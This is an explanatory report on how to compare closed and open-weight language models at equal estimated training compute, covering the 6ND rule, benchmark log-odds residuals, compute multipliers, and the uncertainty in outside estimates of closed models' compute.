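# Comparing Closed and Open AI Models at Equal Estimated Training Compute

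## What is compared, and how a gap becomes a multiplier

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adapt to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers can use it only through a product or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. The best closed models usually score higher than open ones on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, put the open models' lag at about four months in early 2026.

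Developers of closed models have often used more compute, so when a closed model beats an open one on a leaderboard, the gap may reflect both extra compute and better recipe knowledge. Recipe knowledge is what a developer knows about data, architecture and training methods that raises capability at fixed compute. A rival with enough money can buy compute, but it has to discover recipe knowledge, copy it or hire people who have it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes part of a model's score to scale, part to progress that the whole field shares, part to what one developer does better than others, and the rest to the particular model.

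The usual method is to compare closed and open models at equal training compute and express any remaining difference in score as a compute-equivalent multiplier. This is the factor by which the open developer would have to increase its training compute to match the closed model's score. A multiplier of 4 means that the open developer, keeping its own methods, would need four times the compute.

### The models and their training

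*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include several language models, as well as steps before and after them. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which splits text into short units called tokens), a description of its architecture and enough code to run it. The comparison is therefore slightly uneven, because the closed side may be a whole system to which outsiders assign a single compute figure.

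According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers who publish weights keep back their training code and data, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. This matters for the arithmetic below because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but only the developer can supply the number of tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI's 2026 table has no training-compute entry for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026.

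Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on human preferences, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Meta's paper on its open-weight Llama 3 family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that post-training strongly improved coding and reasoning and also made the model follow instructions.

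The two stages can use very different amounts of compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 2.788 million hours of processor time, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2% (own calculation). The share may be quite different for other models. Where it is this small, a developer who is good at post-training can raise a model's scores with almost no increase in its compute figure. The gain will look like recipe knowledge, and most of it is, by the definition above.

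### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Conventions for counting them vary somewhat. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the organisation's model database, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, includes the pretraining of any base model the developer builds on, and records fine-tuning separately. It counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

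For language models nearly everybody starts from one rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the 6 by counting the operations in matrix multiplications. For each parameter and token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, calculates how the error changes with the parameter and how it changes with the incoming number. The second result is needed to continue the calculation into the layer before. Each of these two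 calculations takes another two operations, bringing the total to six.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. By the same chapter's approximation, attention adds a fraction T/(8W) to the total, where T is the length of the text the model handles at once and W is the width of its internal representation. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384, and Meta pretrained it mostly on stretches of about 8,000 tokens, so attention adds roughly 6% (own calculation), which is small compared with the other uncertainties in this subject.

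Two models from 2024 serve as worked cases. They are old by now, but their developers published both N and D. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

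6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This agrees with the entry in Epoch AI's table. Llama's figure is about 11.5 times DeepSeek's (own calculation).

The compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters rather than the full 671 billion because only 37 billion are active for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through every parameter. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer holds many smaller networks, called experts, in place of one large block of parameters. A router computes an affinity score between the token and each expert and selects the few experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds their weighted outputs to those of shared experts, which process every token. Unselected experts do no arithmetic for that token on the forward or backward pass, so the six operations per parameter apply only to the active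 parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates compute for a range of open models, also counts only active parameters, using 13 billion for Trinity Large rather than its total of 400 billion.

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give DeepSeek-V3 about 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the correct figure, and would place it above Llama 3.1 405B (own calculation). The correct count leaves out the idle experts, although they increase what the model can store. Any benefit from them will therefore show up as better performance at the same compute, which the comparison treats as recipe knowledge.

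### From compute to test scores

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate the resources spent on a model to its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Kaplan and colleagues found that if the developer chooses the model's size well, loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point (own calculation). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and data (D), L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Scaling laws are useful in practice because developers can estimate the gain from a bigger run before paying for it, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But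 the laws are empirical, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and that a scaling law holds only locally.

Leaderboards report the share of questions answered correctly, and outsiders usually cannot measure a closed model's pretraining loss, so the comparison needs a way to relate compute to scores. Meta developed one when it planned Llama 3.1 405B. Its researchers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and fitted a straight line relating compute to the log probability the models assigned to the correct answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating that log probability to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the finished model's accuracy.

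The S shape is what makes raw percentages awkward. A weak model gains little from more compute at first, then gains quickly, and near the top the gains shrink again because few questions remain to be won. Log-odds straighten the curve. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

that is, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. Some values (own calculation):

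| Score | Right answers per wrong answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 1.73 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 2.94 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds. Raising it from 85% to 95% is also a gain of ten percentage points, but it adds 1.21, because the model has to eliminate two thirds of its remaining errors.

There is decent evidence that this transformation suits the data. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected results for 77 open models and reduced eight benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability. Within each model family, the main measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. An S-shaped function then related the measures to scores on harder tasks.

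Multiple-choice tests need one more adjustment, since a model that guesses among four options already gets 25%. Mertens and colleagues rescale their scores so that guessing counts as zero before they take log-odds. The usual formula is (p − g)/(1 − g), where p is the original score and g is the score from guessing. With four options, scores of 70% and 60% become 60% and 47%, and the gap grows from 0.44 to 0.54 in log-odds (own calculation). Analysts who skip this step will get different multipliers from the same test results.

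### The residual and the multiplier

With scores in log-odds, the expected performance of a baseline recipe is a straight line:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(C)

The constant a is the line's height, and the slope b is the gain in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. For MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.79 across 809 models. At that slope, ten times the compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2 (own calculation).

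The residual, r, is the part of a benchmark difference that remains after adjusting for training compute. For a single model it is the distance above or below the baseline line. For a closed and an open model it is

r = (log-odds of closed − log-odds of open) − b × log₁₀(C of closed / C of open)

If the two used equal compute, the last term vanishes and the residual is simply the gap in log-odds.

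Turning r into a multiplier takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a closed model trained with compute C sits r above the open recipe's line, at a + b log₁₀(C) + r. How far would the open developer have to move along its own line to reach the same height? Call the factor M:

a + b log₁₀(M × C) = a + b log₁₀(C) + r

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a and b log₁₀(C) cancel on both sides and leave b log₁₀(M) = r. Hence

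M = 10^(r / b)

Mertens and colleagues derive their compute factors in this way. Ruan and colleagues had used a similar method, estimating how much compute a model in a reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would need to match a given model. Dividing that amount by the compute the given model actually used gives a multiplier.

In an invented example, a closed and an open model have the same training compute. The closed model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly, the open model answers 60%, and the slope is 0.8.

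- Log-odds of the closed model: ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85
- Log-odds of the open model: ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41
- Residual: 0.44, working with unrounded figures
- Multiplier: 10^(0.44/0.8) = 10^0.55 ≈ 3.6

The open developer would need about 3.6 times the compute to reach 70%. As a check, log₁₀(3.6) is about 0.55, and multiplying it by the slope of 0.8 gives 0.44. Adding that to the open model's 0.41 gives 0.85, which corresponds to 70%. If the scores had been 95% and 85%, the same ten-point lead would have given a multiplier of about 33 (all own calculations).

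When two models differ in training compute, only the adjustment term changes. In the two worked cases from 2024, Meta reports 73.3% on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek reports 75.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The gap in log-odds is 0.14 in DeepSeek's favour, but DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute. At a slope of 0.79, the residual is 0.98 and the multiplier is about 17 (own calculation from the developers' scores, without the correction for guessing).

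Both models are open-weight, so secrecy about weights cannot explain the 17. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after the other model and activates only some of its parameters, and DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher in post-training. A residual includes the effects of all these differences, along with noise and any difference in how the two companies ran the test. Regressions across many models can at least separate out the effect of release date. They estimate a developer effect, which is how much better one developer's models score than others at the same compute and date. The formula for M converts this effect in the same way.

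### What the calculation takes for granted

The algebra is sound, but it assumes that the compute figures are right, that equal compute means comparable training, and that knowledge can be exchanged for compute at a fixed rate.

An error in the compute estimates changes the multiplier by the same factor. If the closed model in the invented example had actually used three times its estimated compute, the true multiplier would be 3.6 divided by 3, or 1.2, and nearly all of the apparent advantage would disappear (own calculation). Errors of that size are common, and Epoch AI allows for a factor of three in either direction even for entries it marks as confident.

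Very different training runs can also have the same estimated compute, because 6ND depends only on the product of parameters and tokens. In *UberWeb*'s table, for example, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens and one with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens both come out at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. N and D enter separately in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the two models need not reach the same loss. Developers often overtrain on purpose, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens than would minimise loss for the compute, usually because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta did this with the smaller Llama 3 models but kept the 405B model close to the optimal size predicted by its scaling laws. An overtrained model scores lower than a model trained optimally with the same compute, and in a comparison at equal compute this shortfall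 will look like missing knowledge.

The derivation used a fixed rate of exchange: both recipes had the same slope, so their lines were parallel and the multiplier was the same at every scale. If better methods change the slope as well as the height, M depends on where along the lines it is measured, and a figure from small models may be badly wrong for large ones. M may not even exist if the weaker recipe levels off below the target score. Researchers' estimates of the slope vary. Mertens and colleagues divided the major developers' models at the median compute and estimated a slope of 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger. With those slopes, the lead of 70% over 60% in the invented example gives a multiplier of 2.5 or 8.8, respectively (own calculation).

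## How outsiders estimate the training compute of closed models

Meta and DeepSeek published parameter and token counts, so anyone can check the compute figures for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither number for their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate their training compute. The best-documented estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database lists training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. It lists training compute for a much smaller share of closed models, and some of those figures can't be used to compare models at equal compute because of how Epoch AI's researchers obtained them.

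### Counting operations and timing hardware

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise it prefers to count operations with the 6ND rule, multiplying by the number of passes through the dataset. This occasionally works for a closed model. Epoch AI put ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP using a parameter count and a dataset size.

More often the only clues concern the hardware, and the calculation becomes

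C ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second in the chip's specification. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically manage 30–50%. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is a processor made by NVIDIA). OpenAI did not state the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

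2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The method is accurate when its inputs are good. For Llama 2 70B, Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which Epoch AI converts to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more (own calculation). For closed models, though, the inputs tend to come from leaks, satellite images and executives' remarks.

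A remark about training cost can be enough for a rough estimate of compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a formula for converting operations to dollars. In reverse, the number of operations is the cost divided by the hourly price of a chip, multiplied by 3,600 seconds, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the cost was $40 million, at $2 an hour for an H100, a newer NVIDIA chip with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, it would cover 20 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (own calculation). Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the same kind of remark.

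### Number formats and post-training

Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so the hardware method's estimate depends on the number format used in training. For the H800, a version of the H100, Denain and Wu use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. For the same chips, training days and utilisation, the estimate is therefore 1.5 times as high for 8-bit training as for 16-bit (own calculation). An outsider who guesses the wrong format will be off by that factor, in addition to any other errors.

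Post-training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI defines a model's total as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but it has a fine-tuning figure for only 7% of its entries, so for many models the recorded total is effectively the pretraining compute. This omission made little difference while post-training was small. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until new methods for training reasoning models arrived around September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's first such models, the o-series, Epoch AI could only estimate the extra training at between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

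Chip-hours also give a less reliable estimate of compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the model has to generate large amounts of text, which uses the hardware less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for this stage.

### Inferring compute from test scores

If nothing useful is known about the parameters, data or hardware, the remaining evidence is how well the model performs. Epoch AI used scores to estimate compute for several closed language models of 2024 and early 2025, in four steps:

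1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models with known training compute and for the models in question.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute to the models with known compute. The researchers kept only models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because they expected the closed models to be more efficient than Llama 3.
3. Find the point on the curve that matches the closed model's score, and take the corresponding compute.
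4. Take the median of the results across all the tests.

To check the method, the researchers held out models whose compute they knew and estimated that compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method made one of its larger errors on DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which it estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 scored unusually well for its compute, and the method cannot distinguish a better training recipe from more compute.

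The researchers did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because those models' scores also depend on the compute they use while answering. They also left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because it came out later than the reference models and benefited from newer methods, so its scores would have implied more compute than Google used.

Some estimates are based on comparisons with other models. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, reasoning that it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5. A model's performance can also influence the estimate. Inflection said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the model outperformed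 a predecessor trained with that much compute.

### Confidence grades and missing figures

Epoch AI grades each entry by how far the true value might be from the recorded one. Each grade has a range that is meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Grade | Range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the details, or only the utilisation is missing |
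| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Something further is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

The middle grade covers a wider range than its name suggests, since the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. The grades are also easy to misread, because a single grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects the most uncertain of whichever fields contain a value. In Epoch AI's 2026 table, Google's closed model Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B is marked "Confident" but has no compute figure, so the grade presumably refers to its 8 billion parameters.

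In a sample of 68 closed models from that table, 11 have a compute figure, compared with 27 of 37 open-weight models. Both counts are this report's own, and versions of one closed model are counted once. None of the 13 closed models in the sample released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a figure. The most recent closed model with one is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. Comparisons that depend on these figures therefore cover only a minority of the closed models released from 2023 to 2025 and none released since.

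### GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5

Three OpenAI models show how much the quality of the evidence varies. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the figure comes from second-hand reports about the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put the run at about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. With 95 days and a utilisation of one third, the result is

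25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This report's own calculation of GPT-4's training compute matches the entry in Epoch AI's table. Epoch grades that estimate "Likely", which gives a 90% range of 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its documentation is more cautious and uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had no comparable leak, and Epoch AI inferred its training compute from its test scores as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4o's compute is blank in the 2026 table.

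Estimates for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, have varied the most. Epoch AI at first inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's scores. The 2026 table lists 3.8 × 10²⁶, almost six times as much, with the grade "Likely".

The hardware evidence supports the higher number. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate to estimate that the cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted between 90 and 165 days. Combining the two low values with 30% utilisation gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and combining the two high values with 50% gives 7 × 10²⁶ (own calculation, at 16-bit speed). The current entry is well within that range, and the earlier one is below it.

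Mertens and colleagues use a far larger number in their regression, 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4.0 × 10²⁷). They took parameter and token counts for 16 models, including large proprietary ones, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for models whose developers disclose little. They say it was the only source they knew of for large proprietary models, acknowledge substantial uncertainty, and repeat the analysis without those 16 models.

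| Source of the GPT-4.5 figure | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Epoch AI's 2026 entry (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, inferred from scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 table | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| LifeArchitect.ai, used by Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 10.5 |

The LifeArchitect.ai figure is hard to reconcile with what outsiders know about the hardware. If 100,000 H100s ran nonstop for 165 days at their full 8-bit speed, they would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations, a little over half the required number (own calculation, using Denain and Wu's 8-bit speed). OpenAI may have used more chips than the satellite images suggest, but at any realistic utilisation it would have needed several times as many.

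A large error in the figure is plausible because the estimate multiplies a guess at the number of parameters by a guess at the number of training tokens. If each guess is three times too high, the product is nine times too high. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, using its total rather than active parameters would inflate the result further. OpenAI has not published the model's architecture, so this is only a possible explanation.

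### Why company spending does not reveal one run

Companies' compute budgets are often easier to find than details of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP (own calculation). The LifeArchitect.ai figure for GPT-4.5 is therefore roughly equal to all the compute that OpenAI's research and development spending would have bought that year.

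Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of that budget went to the runs that produced released models, a share that covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the o-series and the video model Sora Turbo. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. Two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% of the total at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax without its video models. An outsider who assumed 10% could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and would still have to divide the result among several models.

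A lab's compute budget can grow while its flagship training run shrinks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, which required experiments that added to its spending but not to the compute of the final run. Epoch AI has since reported that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but this does not imply that its training runs also tripled in size.

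Accounting adds further uncertainty. The 2024 total comes from documents shown to investors that September, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. It also includes $2 billion that Epoch AI obtained by assuming that OpenAI spreads its research compute costs over two years. A dollar spent on experiments also buys fewer operations than one spent on a final run, because failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle. A budget therefore gives at best a rough upper bound on the compute used in a single run.

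### How a compute error changes the multiplier

Suppose the estimate for a closed model's compute is k times the true value. Hold the open recipe's line fixed, with height a and slope b as before. Let r be the residual and M the multiplier that the analyst would find with the true compute. The inflated estimate moves the closed model to the right by log₁₀(k), where the open line is higher by b × log₁₀(k). The apparent residual r′ shrinks by the same amount:

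r′ = r − b × log₁₀(k)

Dividing by b and raising 10 to the result gives the apparent multiplier:

M′ = 10^(r′ / b) = 10^(r / b) / k = M / k

Overstating the closed model's compute k-fold therefore understates its multiplier k-fold. The slope cancels, so this holds for any test and any pair of scores, provided the line is fitted only to open models. If the fit includes closed models, errors in their compute also change the slope, and the resulting error in the multiplier is generally not k-fold.

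The multiplier of 3.6 in the invented example holds only if compute was equal. If the closed developer had used only a third of the estimated amount, the multiplier would be about 11 (own calculation). For GPT-4.5, replacing the LifeArchitect.ai figure with Epoch AI's 2026 entry would raise any multiplier calculated against a fixed open line by a factor of 10.5.

If Epoch AI grades its estimate of the closed model's compute "Likely", the multiplier of 3.6 could be anywhere from 0.36 to 36, and if the grade is "Speculative", anywhere from about 0.12 to 110 (own calculation, treating the open model's compute as exact). A multiplier below 1 would mean that the closed developer had the less efficient recipe, so a single comparison with a closed model often cannot establish which developer's recipe was more efficient.

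Averaging over many models reduces uncertainty if the errors are independent. With 16 closed models graded "Likely", the uncertainty in the average multiplier would shrink from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 1.8 (own calculation, using the geometric mean and assuming errors that are symmetric on a logarithmic scale). But outsiders rely on the same leaks and assumptions about utilisation, so their errors may well be in the same direction, and averaging does not reduce a shared error. Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' training compute have typically been too high, which would make multipliers based on them too low.

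### Estimates that already contain the answer

Compute estimates inferred from test scores are imprecise and, more seriously, can't show how efficient a closed model's developer is relative to the reference curve used to make them. The analyst estimates the model's compute by finding the amount at which the curve reaches the model's score, so the model's distance from that curve is zero whatever the developer's real efficiency.

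Suppose a closed model used compute C and has a real multiplier of M relative to the open recipe. The open line reaches the model's score at M × C, so the analyst estimates M × C, which is too high by a factor of M. By the error rule, the apparent multiplier is M divided by M, or 1. In the invented example, the analyst would credit the closed developer with 3.6 times the compute it used and conclude that its methods were no better than anyone else's.

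In practice the result is rarely exactly 1. Epoch AI used a reference group that was more efficient than many open models. If that group's multiplier relative to the open recipe were 2, the estimate in the example would be 1.8 times the true compute and the apparent multiplier would be 2 (own calculation). That multiplier reflects only the reference models' efficiency, not the closed model's. Using one set of tests to infer the compute and another to measure the residual does not solve the problem, because the residual then mostly reflects whether the model is relatively better at the second set than at the first.

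The bias can also hide a disadvantage. GPT-4.5's scores corresponded to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the 2025 reference curves. If it used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it needed about six times as much compute as the reference models would have for the same scores, a multiplier of 0.17 (own calculation). An analyst who relied on the figure inferred from its scores would have found GPT-4.5 about as efficient as the reference models.

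The affected models include some of the best-known closed models of 2024 and early 2025. In its 2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It used both scores and hardware information for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2. An estimate by analogy can also depend on scores indirectly, as when Epoch AI used a range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help estimate the compute of Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's 2026 table no longer gives figures for GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but comparisons that took compute data from the 2025 list may still contain the inferred values.

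Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores relate to compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out. Filtering them out removes the circularity but also removes several closed models from an already small sample.

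## What laboratories have disclosed about compute and pretraining loss

In late 2026, two developers of closed models published some of the measurements that outsiders had been trying to reconstruct. OpenAI released a series of pretraining losses on 22 November. Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss series and a statement about training compute by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

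### Anthropic's statement about compute

According to Kaplan, better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total compute is now a worse indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a stronger claim from the same post, that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

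Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on social media that day. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, he also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data. He made the comparison as part of an argument about regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. That would follow if less efficient rivals need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train models of similar ability, and so are already covered.

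Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a figure for any single model or explained how Anthropic counts training compute. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Other counting choices could still change the totals a good deal. Anthropic might count a base model's pretraining again for every release built on it, as Epoch AI does, or count only the new training. The model also generates a lot of text during reinforcement learning, and a developer could include or leave out the compute this takes.

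Anthropic also has reasons to favor low compute figures. They suggest efficiency, which helps it compete for customers and researchers, and they support its case that regulators should look beyond the size of a training run. But McCandlish was arguing for a rule that he expects to weigh more heavily on his own company, and he accepted that the disclosure hurts Anthropic competitively. Both points make an outright falsehood less likely.

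The disclosure is still incomplete, because Anthropic chose what to release. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, inspected internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Details of a training recipe would help most in explaining a residual, but they are presumably among the information Anthropic most wants to protect.

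### How one outside estimate changed

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of frontier training runs on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess in a reply to backslashN and discussed which assumptions might have been wrong.

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
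| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in H100s' worth of compute | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 0.6–0.7 | 0.4 |

The first two rows are enough to reconstruct the totals. If a model has N active parameters and sees t tokens for each of them, then D = t × N, and the 6ND rule becomes 6 × t × N²:

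Earlier: 6 × 120 × (650 × 10⁹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Revised: 6 × 60 × (450 × 10⁹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The new total is lower by a factor of about 4.2 (own calculation). Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of 2. The smaller model accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1, because it does less arithmetic per token and, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, trains on fewer tokens.

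Changing the hardware assumptions gives a similar answer. Nesov takes 8-bit arithmetic to be twice as fast as 16-bit on chips of that generation, so assuming 16-bit instead of 8-bit halves the number of operations. Assuming half as much hardware halves it again. Together, these changes reduce the estimate from 3 × 10²⁶ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations (own calculation).

Utilisation affects the estimate less directly, because Nesov inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic earns by running it. For a given price and profit margin, the inferred model is smaller if the chips serving customers work at 40% of their peak than if they work at 60–70%, because each operation costs more.

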